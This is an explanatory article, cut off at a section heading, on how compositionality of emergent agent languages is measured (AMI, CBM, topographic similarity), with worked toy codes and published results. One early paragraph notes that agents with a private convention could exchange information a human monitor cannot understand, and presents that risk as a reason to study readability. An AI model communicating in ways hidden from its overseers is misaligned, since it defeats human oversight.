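# Measuring compositionality in emergent languages: what CBM, CI, AMI, BOS and POS measure and why they disagree

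## Words, concepts and five small example codes

Emergent communication is a branch of AI research in which artificial agents, usually small neural networks, learn to send each other messages while they solve a task together. The agents start with a stock of meaningless symbols and receive rewards only for success at the task, so any meaning the symbols acquire is a convention the agents develop during training. The result is called an emergent language, or emergent code. Researchers most often ask whether such a code is compositional, that is, whether the meaning of a whole message follows from the meanings of its parts, as the meaning of "red triangle" follows from "red" and "triangle".

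Researchers usually measure compositionality with a score between 0 and 1. Five scores are common: adjusted mutual information (AMI), concept best matching (CBM), context independence (CI), positional disentanglement (POS) and bag-of-symbols disentanglement (BOS). All five are meant to measure roughly the same property, but they can disagree almost completely. In *CtD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2025) report a code that scored 1.00 on AMI and 0.01 on CI. One can trace the causes of such disagreements by hand, using a little information theory and a few codes small enough to print in full.

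### The game and its vocabulary

Most of these codes come from some version of a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The best-known version, according to the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), has two players. A sender sees a target, such as a picture of a red triangle, and writes a message. A receiver gets the message and a set of candidates, made up of the target and some other objects called distractors. Both agents succeed if the receiver picks the target. In a second version, the receiver sees no candidates and must reconstruct the target's properties from the message alone. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov et al., 2020) uses this reconstruction game, partly because the number and kind of distractors affect the code that emerges.

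Suppose the sender sees the red triangle and writes "ba ki". Each syllable is a word, meaning one discrete symbol (some papers write "symbol" or "token"), and the whole sequence is the message. The syllables are just a way to print the words; in the networks, a word is a choice from a numbered list or a short vector. Colour and shape are attributes, the dimensions on which the objects vary. A concept is one value of an attribute, such as red, and a phrase is the set of concepts that labels an input, here "red triangle". The phrases come from the researchers' labels, and the game doesn't require the agents to use one word per concept.

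People want to read such codes largely for oversight, because agents with a private convention could exchange information that a human monitor would not understand or even notice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes this risk for models that explain other models' internal states.

Agents can succeed at the game with a code that people can't read. Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents that communicated almost perfectly about new combinations of attributes, but the researchers could find no stable meaning for the individual words in their codes. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, attribute this to the game itself. If both agents look at the same single picture, they can identify it by any quirk of its pixels and don't need a general idea like "triangle". Mu and Goodman's remedy was to show the sender several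 targets at once, for instance ten different red triangles, so that the simplest useful message describes what the targets have in common. The trained agents discussed below play games of this kind.

Chaabouni and colleagues contrast an intuitively compositional code with one that is not. In the first, a word *r* refers to red and a word *l* refers to light weight, and the sender puts the two side by side for a red, light object. In the second, *r* and *l* refer to red and light only when they occur together, and other combinations of words express red and light elsewhere. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) makes the same intuition more demanding: words must map to human concepts, a message must mean the same as the phrase formed from the matching concepts, and the agents must succeed with it.

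Both accounts are narrow by linguistic standards. Human languages also have words that modify or negate other words, as "not" does in "not red", and simple juxtaposition cannot express that. The narrow accounts are probably good enough for agents that only list an object's properties.

### Entropy and mutual information

AMI, POS and BOS rest on two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value:

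$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. If an object has one of four equally likely colours, the entropy of its colour is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify the colour. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is lower when they are not equally likely. The answer to "is it red?" is yes a quarter of the time, so its entropy is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.415 \approx 0.81$ bits, compared with 1 bit if yes and no were equally likely. A variable that never changes has an entropy of 0.

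Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. For example, a sender might use the word "ba" for red and green objects and "be" for blue and yellow ones. If the four colours are equally likely, the receiver's uncertainty about the colour is 2 bits before the message arrives. Either word leaves two equally likely colours, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The mutual information between word and colour is therefore $2 - 1 = 1$ bit. It would be 2 bits if each colour had its own word, and 0 if the sender picked words regardless of colour.

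The calculation always gives the same result in either direction. Here the two words are equally frequent, so the entropy of the word is 1 bit. The colour determines the word, so the entropy that remains once the colour is known is 0 bits, and $1 - 0 = 1$.

The conditional entropy of a sender's messages given the concept is low when the same concept reliably gets the same message. Mu and Goodman measured it for agents in a world of coloured shapes. It was 7.3 for agents that played with a single object and 2.4 for agents that had to describe a set of objects, with sender and receiver looking at different examples. The comparison is a bit rough because the single-object game covered only 30 of the 312 concepts in the other game. The single-object agents had the higher accuracy despite their higher entropy. A low value alone also proves little, since a sender that always writes the same message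 has a conditional entropy of 0 and communicates nothing.

### Five codes for sixteen objects

Real agents produce messy codes, and nobody knows in advance how compositional they are, so it is better to start with hand-written codes, whose structure is known. Chaabouni and colleagues wrote three such miniature languages for objects that have two attributes with four values each. The five codes below describe a world of the same size.

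The world has four colours (red, green, blue, yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star), each numbered 1 to 4 in that order, which makes 16 objects. The sender sees every object equally often, and so many times that the frequencies in the data equal the true probabilities and no pattern arises by chance. Every message has two words. Identifying an object takes 4 bits, 2 for the colour and 2 for the shape. Fushan Li and Michael Bowling used a similar set-up in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), where they trained agents to describe objects with eight colours and four shapes in two-word messages.

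| Object | Fixed order | Varying order | Holistic | Merged words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | ba ka | ba ka | ba ka | ba ka | ba/pa ka/ga |
| red square | ba ke | ke ba | be ki | ba ka | ba/pa ke/ge |
| red triangle | ba ki | ba ki | bi ko | ba ke | ba/pa ki/gi |
| red star | ba ko | ko ba | bo ke | ba ke | ba/pa ko/go |
| green circle | be ka | ka be | be ke | ba ka | be/pe ka/ga |
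| green square | be ke | be ke | ba ko | ba ka | be/pe ke/ge |
| green triangle | be ki | ki be | bo ki | ba ke | be/pe ki/gi |
| green star | be ko | be ko | bi ka | ba ke | be/pe ko/go |
| blue circle | bi ka | bi ka | bi ki | be ka | bi/pi ka/ga |
| blue square | bi ke | ke bi | bo ka | be ka | bi/pi ke/ge |
| blue triangle | bi ki | bi ki | ba ke | be ke | bi/pi ki/gi |
| blue star | bi ko | ko bi | be ko | be ke | bi/pi ko/go |
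| yellow circle | bo ka | ka bo | bo ko | be ka | bo/po ka/ga |
| yellow square | bo ke | bo ke | bi ke | be ka | bo/po ke/ge |
| yellow triangle | bo ki | ki bo | be ka | be ke | bo/po ki/gi |
| yellow star | bo ko | bo ko | ba ki | be ke | bo/po ko/go |

The fixed-order code is the standard example of compositionality. It has four words for the colours and four others for the shapes, and the colour word always comes first, as an English adjective usually comes before its noun. A receiver with an eight-entry dictionary can decode all 16 messages, including any it has not seen before.

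The varying-order code has the same eight words, with the same meanings, as the fixed-order code. The colour word comes first when the colour's number plus the shape's number is even, and otherwise the shape word comes first. So the red triangle (1 + 3) is "ba ki", while the red square (1 + 2) is "ke ba". The receiver can still decode every message with the same eight-entry dictionary, because no colour word is also a shape word. But each position now holds a colour word half the time and a shape word the other half. The parity rule is there only to give each object a single message, so that the two codes differ only in word order.

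In the holistic code the messages have meanings and the words have none. The construction uses Latin squares. A Latin square of order 4 is a 4 × 4 grid filled with four symbols so that each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and every column. Two such squares are orthogonal if, laid on top of each other, they produce all 16 possible pairs of symbols. Let the rows be colours and the columns shapes, take the first word of each message from one square and the second word from the other, and the holistic column of the table results:

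| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | ba ka | be ki | bi ko | bo ke |
| **green** | be ke | ba ko | bo ki | bi ka |
| **blue** | bi ki | bo ka | ba ke | be ko |
| **yellow** | bo ko | bi ke | be ka | ba ki |

Every object has its own message, so a receiver with a 16-line phrase book plays perfectly. Now look at a single word. "Ba" occurs in the messages for the red circle, the green square, the blue triangle and the yellow star: once with every colour and once with every shape. On hearing "ba" alone, the receiver knows no more about the colour than before, and no more about the shape. In bits, the first word has a mutual information of 0 with colour and 0 with shape, and yet of 2 with the object as a whole, since it narrows 16 objects down to four. The same goes for the second word. The information about colour sits entirely in the combination. (There is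 a pattern in the squares, and someone who knew the arithmetic behind them could reconstruct missing messages. No dictionary of single words would help, however.)

The merged-words code keeps the fixed order but has too few words. "Ba" covers red and green, "be" covers blue and yellow, "ka" covers circle and square, and "ke" covers triangle and star. Each word's meaning is stable but coarse. The code has four messages, each fitting four objects, so a message conveys 2 of the 4 bits needed to identify an object. A receiver that had to name the exact object would be right one time in four.

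In the synonyms code, by contrast, every concept has two interchangeable words, and the sender chooses between them at random with equal probability each time. Red is "ba" or "pa" and circle is "ka" or "ga", while the red triangle can be "ba ki", "ba gi", "pa ki" or "pa gi". That makes 16 words and 64 messages for 16 objects, and the receiver can still decode every message. The first word now has an entropy of 3 bits, but 1 bit comes from the random choice between synonyms, so its mutual information with colour is 2 bits, the same as in the fixed-order code. Synonyms therefore don't reduce the information that a whole position carries about colour, but they do reduce the information that a single word carries. In the fixed-order code, the presence or absence of "ba" shows whether the object is red, which gives 0.81 bits of information about colour. In the synonyms code, a red object gets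 "ba" only half the time, so a message without "ba" may still describe a red object, and the figure drops to 0.29 bits.

All of these departures from the fixed-order code are real concerns. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of codes that people and language models develop, uses separate measures for synonymy (one meaning, several forms), homonymy (one form, several meanings) and freedom of word order, because a single measure of structure would miss such variation.

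It seems clear whether three of the five codes should score high. By intuition and by every definition above, the fixed-order and varying-order codes are compositional and should score high, while the holistic code is not compositional and should not.

Researchers disagree about how compositional the merged-words and synonyms codes are. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a thesis on structure in languages and neural networks, treats compositionality as a yes-or-no property. It argues that people usually use the term to mean compositionality plus maximal regularity, where each meaning has one predictable form. On that view, both codes are compositional and merely irregular or vague. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir instead look for a one-to-one pairing of words and concepts, which neither code fully provides. A measure should therefore at least give the holistic code a low score, but whether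 it should do the same for the synonyms code depends on what one wants to measure.

### The trained agents

Hand-made codes show what a score can do in principle. Most of the numbers for real agents come from the study that Carmeli and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and posted online in January 2026. Its title stands for "Composition through Decomposition", and its value for comparing scores is that it computes all five on the same agents. Four of its datasets have inputs with recognisable parts:

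| Dataset | Input | Concepts | Concepts per phrase | Distinct phrases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THING | list of five attribute values | 50 | 5 | 958 |
| SHAPE | picture of one coloured shape | 17 | 4 | 34 |
| MNIST pairs | picture of two handwritten digits | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| COCO | photograph of everyday objects | 80 | 2 | 26 |

THING is a synthetic dataset with five attributes of ten values each, which gives 100,000 possible objects. SHAPE has five shapes, six colours, and three horizontal and three vertical positions, so a full phrase might be "yellow square, left, centre". A fifth dataset, QRC, encodes five concepts in the image of a QR code.

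These tests differ from the toy world in how often phrases repeat and how many of the concepts they cover. The study's SHAPE and MNIST test sets contain 1,000 samples each. If the THING test set is the same size, nearly all of its 958 phrases occur only once, whereas the toy sender sees every object repeatedly. COCO's 26 two-concept phrases can cover at most 52 of its 80 concepts.

The agents communicate through one of three channels, which differ in how a network produces a discrete word. This is difficult to train with standard methods, which adjust a network in small steps, because a choice between words can't change gradually.

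- Gumbel-softmax (GS) replaces the choice with a smooth approximation during training and switches to real choices afterwards.
- The quantized channel (QT) rounds a short vector of numbers to zeros and ones, and each pattern of bits counts as a word. Six bits give 64 words.
- The codebook channel (CB) keeps a table of learned vectors, one per word. The sender forms an internal vector for its targets and sends the table entries closest to it.

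With GS and QT, a recurrent network generates the words one after another. A codebook message is more like a set of words, in which order has no meaning and no word repeats. This makes it hard to describe an MNIST picture of the number 11, where the same digit appears twice.

The researchers also fixed the size of each channel. GS and the codebook have as many words as the dataset has concepts. QT needs a power of two, so it has 64 words for the 50 concepts of THING and 32 for the 17 of SHAPE, and the spare words leave room for synonyms. The maximum message length equals the phrase length. These settings help the agents a lot, especially codebook agents, which receive the right number of both words and slots. A tidy code from them is therefore evidence of what agents can learn under favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence of what they would develop unaided.

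Training has two stages. In the first, "Decompose", the targets share one concept, for example yellow, and the message is a single word. In the second, "Compose", the targets share a whole phrase, the message has several words, and the agents start from what they learned in the first stage. The study's tables label this regime CtD. A comparison regime, C/D, skips the first stage and trains on whole phrases from scratch. In a zero-shot regime, CtD-ZS, the agents train only on single concepts and are then tested on whole phrases without further training. With the codebook channel, agents that went through the first stage developed orderly codes on THING, SHAPE and MNIST, while agents that skipped it developed muddled ones. Comparing CtD with C/D is therefore a convenient way to see whether the five scores agree or disagree.

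The study uses two games, MREF and DIFF. Most of the numbers come from MREF, in which the sender sees 20 targets and no distractors, and the receiver must find one target among 20 distractors. In DIFF, which follows the design of Mu and Goodman, both agents have 20 targets and 20 distractors, and the receiver judges each candidate separately. Accuracies from the two games are not comparable, because guessing yields about 5% in MREF and 50% in DIFF.

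The codes may differ too. As Denamganaï points out, a speaker that sees the distractors can tailor its message to exclude them. It might then use different messages for the same phrase on different turns. The message counts give this mixed support. After both training stages, codebook agents used 297 distinct messages for the 34 SHAPE phrases in DIFF and 192 in MREF, but for the 15 MNIST phrases they used 23 in DIFF and 32 in MREF.

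## Scoring whole messages with adjusted mutual information (AMI)

Adjusted mutual information measures how closely messages follow phrases without looking at individual words, for example when a sender uses 192 different messages for 34 phrases. It needs only two labels for each test sample: the message $M$ that the sender wrote and the phrase $L$ that describes the input.

$$\mathrm{AMI}(M,L) = \frac{I(M,L) - E[I]}{\max(H(M),H(L)) - E[I]}$$

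The numerator is the mutual information between message and phrase minus $E[I]$, the amount expected by chance. The denominator is the larger of the two entropies minus $E[I]$. Mutual information cannot exceed the smaller entropy, so a code reaches 1 only if message and phrase always determine each other. A score near 0 means that messages and phrases match no better than they would if paired at random, and a sender that always writes the same message scores 0.

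### The correction for chance

Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, devised AMI to compare clusterings, which are divisions of a set of items into groups. Its original purpose was to measure how closely the groups that an algorithm finds match the true ones. For an emergent code, the first clustering groups samples that have the same message, and the second groups samples that have the same phrase.

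Raw mutual information is a poor guide here because it rises when there are many small groups. Suppose the sender writes a new message for every sample. Each message then identifies its phrase, so the mutual information is at its maximum, even if the sender typed the messages at random. Milder versions of the problem are common. Vinh and colleagues randomly assigned items to groups thousands of times and compared each result with a fixed "true" clustering. The average normalised mutual information rose with the number of random groups, most visibly when there were few items per group.

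To calculate $E[I]$, imagine writing every message on a card, shuffling the cards and dealing one to each sample. Each message is still as frequent as before, and so is each phrase, but any link between them is gone. $E[I]$ is the average mutual information over all possible deals. Nobody has to simulate them. If a message occurs $a$ times and a phrase $b$ times among $N$ samples, the probability that they coincide $n$ times follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of $n$ red cards in a hand of $b$ from a deck of $N$ with $a$ red ones:

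$$P(n) = \frac{\binom{a}{n}\binom{N-a}{b-n}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

The expected value adds up the contributions of every message, every phrase and every possible overlap:

$$E[I] = \sum_{\text{messages}}\;\sum_{\text{phrases}}\;\sum_{n} P(n)\,\frac{n}{N}\log_2\frac{N n}{a b}$$

In a small example with four samples, two show red objects and two show blue ones, and the sender writes "ba" twice and "be" twice. The messages can be assigned to the samples in six ways. In two of them the messages match the colours perfectly and the mutual information is 1 bit; in the other four it is 0, so $E[I] = 1/3$ bit. A sender that keeps "ba" for red and "be" for blue scores $(1 - 1/3)/(1 - 1/3) = 1$. One that uses each word once per colour scores $(0 - 1/3)/(1 - 1/3) = -0.5$, so the score can be negative, although with hundreds of samples a random pairing scores very close to 0. If the sender instead writes four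 different messages, the mutual information is 1 bit under every assignment, so the score is $(1 - 1)/(2 - 1) = 0$.

This last case occurred with real agents in *Concept-Best-Matching*, where Carmeli and colleagues deliberately gave some agents a channel that was far too wide. One SHAPE sender wrote 1,000 different messages for 1,000 samples. The game accuracy was 99.1%, so the messages contained something the receiver could use, but the AMI was 0.000 because AMI cannot detect regularity in messages that occur only once.

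The shuffle imitates a sender that picks messages without regard to the phrases but uses each message as often as the real sender does. A high score therefore shows that the real sender's messages are related to the phrases, but it does not show that the messages have meaningful parts.

### The five toy codes

In the toy world the sender sees every object so often that chance patterns disappear. *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) notes that the mutual information of two unrelated labellings is truly zero only for infinitely large sets. In that limit $E[I]$ drops out and AMI is just the mutual information divided by the larger entropy:

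| Code | $H(M)$ in bits | $H(L)$ in bits | $I(M,L)$ in bits | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Varying order | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Holistic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Merged words | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Synonyms | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

The holistic code gets the maximum score because each object has its own message and always gets it, which is all AMI requires. AMI treats each message as an indivisible label, so replacing the 16 messages with the numbers 1 to 16 would not change the score.

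The synonyms code scores lower than the holistic code, even though a person could learn its dictionary in a few minutes and the holistic code has no dictionary. Its sender chooses freely between synonyms for each of the two words in a message, which adds 2 bits to the entropy of the messages and nothing to the mutual information. The score is slightly lower still in a finite test. With 1,000 samples, $E[I]$ would be about 0.8 bits and the score would be about 0.62 instead of 0.67. The merged-words code loses points for the opposite reason, because its messages have too little entropy to tell the phrases apart. The score doesn't distinguish the two faults. A code with four interchangeable words for every concept would have $H(M) = 8$ bits and would also score 0.5. To tell the two kinds of code apart, one has to look at the number of messages or at the two entropies separately.

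The size of the penalty depends on how the denominator combines the two entropies. Mu and Goodman use the maximum, as do Carmeli and colleagues. Vinh and colleagues also proposed versions that use the average or the square root of the product. The version with the average would give the merged-words code 0.67 and the synonyms code 0.80. The maximum is the strictest of the three, so scores from the other versions aren't directly comparable with those in the two papers that use it.

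### Random word order

The varying-order code avoids a penalty only because its parity rule gives each object a single fixed order. If the sender instead chose the order of each message by coin toss, writing either "ba ki" or "ki ba" for the red triangle, a receiver with the eight-entry dictionary would still understand every message. But there would be 32 messages for 16 objects, the entropy of the messages would be 5 bits, and AMI would fall to $4/5 = 0.8$. The loss grows with message length, because four different words can be arranged in 24 orders. A sender that used all 24 equally often for each of 34 equally frequent phrases would score at most 0.53, even if every word always had the same meaning.

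The remedy is to sort the words of each message, say alphabetically, before calculating the score. "Ba ki" and "ki ba" then count as the same message, and the coin-tossing code scores 1 again.

Something like this probably explains an odd result in *CtD*. After both training stages, the codebook agents of Carmeli and colleagues scored 1.00 on SHAPE for both CBM and CI, which are based on individual words, but only 0.78 on AMI. These agents used 192 messages for 34 phrases. *CtD* shows a run with a perfect CBM score in which each of the 17 concepts corresponded to exactly one word. If that also holds for these agents, two messages for the same phrase must contain the same four words and can differ only in their order. The sender selects the table entries most similar to its internal vector, and the ranking of these entries may change from one set of pictures to the next. Sorting the words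 within each message should therefore raise the AMI score to about 1.

Sorting the words in each message is only safe if their order carries no meaning. In a code with just four words, each word might stand for a colour in first position and a shape in second, so that "ba be" is a red square and "be ba" is a green circle. Sorting would merge these two messages and reduce the code's AMI from 1 to 0.81.

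### AMI in Mu and Goodman's games

Mu and Goodman introduced AMI to the study of emergent languages to complement the conditional entropy of messages given concepts. A low conditional entropy rules out inconsistent messages but not ambiguous ones, whereas AMI penalises both.

Mu and Goodman compared three games. In the reference game both agents see the same single target. In the set-reference game they see the same set of different targets, and in the concept game each agent has its own examples of the concept. They ran the games on coloured shapes and on photographs of birds:

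| Game | AMI, shapes | Accuracy on new concepts, shapes | AMI, birds | Accuracy on new concepts, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.04 | 98% | 0.05 | 89% |
| Set reference | 0.59 | 87% | 0.17 | 78% |
| Concept | 0.66 | 75% | 0.26 | 73% |

The more a game forced agents to generalise, the more consistent their messages became and the less often they succeeded. The lower accuracy mostly reflects harder games. As with the conditional entropies, the AMI comparison for shapes is a bit rough, because the reference game covers far fewer concepts. But training still had a large effect when Mu and Goodman tested all the agents on the reference game. Agents trained on that game scored 0.04, compared with 0.43 for those trained on set reference and 0.60 for those trained on the concept game.

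An AMI score of 0.04 is compatible with 98% accuracy because AMI compares messages with the researchers' phrases. Agents that identify a single picture by quirks the phrases don't describe can still communicate very well.

In *CtD*, Carmeli and colleagues take the best of these scores, 0.66, as a sign that showing several targets is probably necessary for compositionality but not sufficient. That may be right, but the score is weak evidence for it, because a compositional code with two synonyms per concept gets about the same score and a holistic code can get 1. In Mu and Goodman's own example of a consistent message, concept-game agents mostly described red triangles with a five-word message that can be written as "d e e e e", and sometimes with "e d e e e". The second message lowers AMI, but neither the score nor the example shows whether any of these words means "red".

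### Topographic similarity

The most popular measure at the time was topographic similarity (also called topographic ρ or TopSim), which Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced in 2006. It measures whether similar meanings get similar messages. One calculates the distance between every two objects or concepts, such as the number of attributes in which they differ, and the distance between every two messages. The distance between messages is usually the edit distance, which is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances and ranges from −1 to 1.

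Unlike AMI, topographic similarity depends on the content of the messages. The fixed-order code gets 1, because objects that differ in one attribute have messages that differ in one word. The varying-order code gets 0.48, because a shared word can appear in different positions. The red circle and the red square share the word "ba", but it stands first in "ba ka" and second in "ke ba", so the edit distance is 2, the same as for two messages with no words in common. The holistic code gets −0.67, because objects that share a colour or a shape never share a word, while some objects that share neither do. Topographic similarity thus identifies the holistic code as non-compositional, which AMI fails to do, but free word order lowers the score considerably.

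Mu and Goodman report both AMI and topographic similarity. They use topographic similarity "to more precisely measure the lexical compositionality" of a code, which AMI is designed not to measure. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir credit them with showing that AMI is the better measure of compositionality because it directly compares messages with phrases, but Mu and Goodman don't make this argument.

Mu and Goodman's results show how far AMI and topographic similarity can diverge. Agents trained on the concept game scored 0.60 on AMI and 0.63 on topographic similarity when evaluated on the reference game, but 0.66 and 0.09 on the concept game. Part of the reason may be that Mu and Goodman measured how far apart two concepts are by the edit distance between their written formulas. "Red" and "not red" are only one word apart by that measure, even though they mean opposite things.

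The two measures also respond differently to the size of the channel. Mu and Goodman varied it from three possible words and at most three words per message to 1,000 possible words and at most 20 per message. AMI tended to fall as the channel grew. They suggest this is probably because a long message offers more chances for a stray word, and AMI counts a message with one stray word as completely new. For example, if each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 2% of two-word messages contain an error, compared with about 18% of 20-word messages. Topographic similarity did not fall in this way, and with coloured shapes it rose, which Mu and Goodman could not explain.

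### Scores for one-word and four-word messages

Message length also dominates the AMI scores that Carmeli and colleagues published in *Concept-Best-Matching* in 2024, before they had the codebook channel:

| Dataset and channel | Words per message | Distinct phrases | Distinct messages | Accuracy | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE, GS | 1 | 17 | 11 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SHAPE, QT | 1 | 17 | 26 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
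| THING, GS | 1 | 50 | 18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| THING, QT | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| SHAPE, GS | 4 | 34 | 226 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| SHAPE, QT | 4 | 34 | 187 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| THING, GS | 4 | 901 | 198 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| THING, QT | 4 | 901 | 450 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

When each message is one word and each phrase is one concept, it doesn't matter that AMI ignores the parts of messages and phrases. But senders can still get similar scores for different reasons. On THING, the GS sender used 18 words for 50 concepts and scored 0.72, while the QT sender used 50 words and scored 0.74. Eighteen words can carry at most 4.2 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify one of 50 equally frequent concepts, which limits the GS score to about 0.74. The GS sender evidently merged concepts but was otherwise very consistent. The QT sender had enough words, so its score must have been lowered by inconsistent use of them.

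When messages have four words, AMI scores collapse, falling much more steeply than accuracy. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that AMI works poorly with large numbers of distinct messages and phrases because it scores whole messages. This is plausible for SHAPE, where the senders wrote five or six times as many messages as there were phrases. It can't be the whole explanation for THING, since their later codebook agents reached 1.00 on a test with 958 phrases. The codes themselves must account for part of the difference. However, a test in which phrases hardly ever repeat is also an odd one for AMI, and on a QR-code dataset with the same property, codes that do badly on every other measure score near 1.

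### A variant and a namesake

Photographs often contain several objects, and few may share the same combination. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, therefore use a variant for images with several labels. They calculate one AMI for each concept and report the average, which they call mAMI. Each AMI measures how well the messages indicate whether a picture contains one concept, such as a giraffe, regardless of what else is in it.

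The variant still treats the message as a single label, so it can't separate the holistic code from the fixed-order one. Its values are also on a different scale. A perfect code no longer gets 1 if each per-concept score compares all the messages with a yes-or-no label, such as "red" or "not red", and keeps the maximum in the denominator. In the toy world, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits and the messages have 4, so the fixed-order code would get about 0.20. An mAMI of 0.20 and an AMI of 0.20 could therefore describe very different codes.

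*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) uses "AMI" for a different quantity, algorithmic mutual information. This is how much shorter the description of an object's two parts becomes when they are described together instead of separately. It equals the summed lengths of the shortest computer programs that output each part, minus the length of the shortest program that outputs both. It involves no phrases, test samples or correction for chance, and nobody can calculate it exactly because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

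## Pairing words with concepts by best matching (CBM)

Concept best matching (CBM) uses the best possible dictionary for a code, with at most one concept per word and one word per concept, and measures how much of the sender's word use this dictionary explains. Carmeli and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024, partly because AMI and topographic similarity give a score without showing what the individual words mean.

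### Counting, pairing and dividing

The procedure first counts, for each pair of a word and a concept, how often the word is in the message while the concept is in the phrase. If the sender writes "ba ki" for the red triangle, four counts go up by one: "ba" with red, "ba" with triangle, "ki" with red and "ki" with triangle. All four pairs are counted because it is not yet known which word belongs to which concept.

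The counts define a weighted bipartite graph. Words are on one side and concepts on the other, a line connects each word to every concept it has occurred with, and the count is the weight of the line. One then selects lines so that no two share a word or a concept and their total weight is as large as possible. If $q_{wc}$ is the count for word $w$ and concept $c$, and $B$ is any such one-to-one pairing, the score is

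$$\mathrm{CBM} = \frac{\max_B \sum_{(w,c) \in B} q_{wc}}{\sum_i \max(m_i, l_i)}$$

where $m_i$ is the length of the message for sample $i$ and $l_i$ the length of its phrase. The denominator takes the longer of the two so that senders can't gain by padding. Suppose a sender in the toy world put all eight words into every message. Every word would then occur with every concept, and the best pairing would have a total weight of 32 for the 16 objects, the same as for the fixed-order code. But the denominator would be $16 \times 8 = 128$ instead of 32, so the score would be 0.25. Messages that are too short also lose points. A sender that names only the colour gets 0.5.

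Finding the best pairing is harder than it looks. In this example a sender describes 40 coloured objects with one word each:

| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ba** | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| **be** | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| **bi** | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The best matching pairs "ba" with green (9), "be" with red (9) and "bi" with blue (6), which gives a total of 24 and a score of $24/40 = 0.6$. A greedy approach, which repeatedly takes the largest count still possible, would pair "ba" with red (10), "bi" with blue (6) and "be" with green (1), for a total of only 17.

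With three words one can check all six pairings, but with 17 words and 17 concepts, as in SHAPE, there are about 356 trillion. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955 and named after the work of two Hungarian mathematicians, finds the best one quickly. First, replace each count with its distance from the largest count in the table, here 10, so that the best pairing has the smallest total. Then subtract the smallest number in each row from the whole row, and do the same for each column. Every complete pairing uses one cell from each row and each column, so these subtractions lower all totals equally and don't change which pairing is best. The result is:

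| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ba** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **be** | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| **bi** | 5 | 2 | 0 |

No number is negative, so a pairing that uses only zeros must be the best. "Be" has its only zero at red and "bi" at blue, which leaves green for "ba". A larger table may not have a complete pairing of zeros yet. In that case, the next step is to cover all the zeros with as few rows and columns as possible, subtract the smallest uncovered number from every uncovered cell, and add it to every cell covered twice. These steps are repeated until the zeros allow a complete pairing. If there are more words than concepts, dummy concepts with counts of 0 are added to make the table square.

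### The five toy codes

For the toy codes, one can do the matching by eye. The table's values are for a sender that sees each of the 16 objects once, and those for the synonyms code are averages. The last three columns show error rates that Carmeli and colleagues report alongside the score.

| Code | Pairs × weight | CBM | Ambiguity | Paraphrase | Unmatched concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 8 × 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
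| Varying order | 8 × 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holistic | 8 × 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged words | 4 × 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Synonyms | 8 × 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

CBM ignores word order completely, so the varying-order code gets full marks, even if the sender tosses a coin for the order.

The holistic code gets 0.25 although none of its words has a meaning. Each word occurs once with every colour and once with every shape, so any pairing of the eight words with the eight concepts gives eight matches out of 32. All 40,320 pairings are equally good, so the resulting dictionary is arbitrary. Unlike AMI, CBM has no correction for chance, and it can't reach 0 because the best pairing always includes at least one line. For a balanced code of this kind and unlimited data, the lowest score is the number of attributes divided by the number of concepts, which is 2/8 here, 4/17 (0.24) in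 a world like SHAPE and 5/50 (0.1) in one like THING. The lowest score is higher on finite test sets because chance patterns also add matches to the best pairing. Two codes with the same CBM score on different datasets may therefore not be equally good.

The merged-words and synonyms codes both get 0.5. In the merged-words code, "ba" means both red and green, but the dictionary can list only one of them, so half of the word's uses don't count. In the synonyms code, "ba" and "pa" both mean red, and the dictionary lists one and discards the other. A sender would also get 0.5 if it had a proper word for each concept but used it only half the time, and otherwise picked a wrong colour or shape word at random. A person could read the synonyms code perfectly but would often be misled by this sender.

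These ties arise because CBM counts only what fits the pairing, regardless of whether the rest is orderly or random. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) discusses the same weakness in measures that compare clusterings, where it is known as the "problem of matching".

### Ambiguity, paraphrase and unmatched concepts

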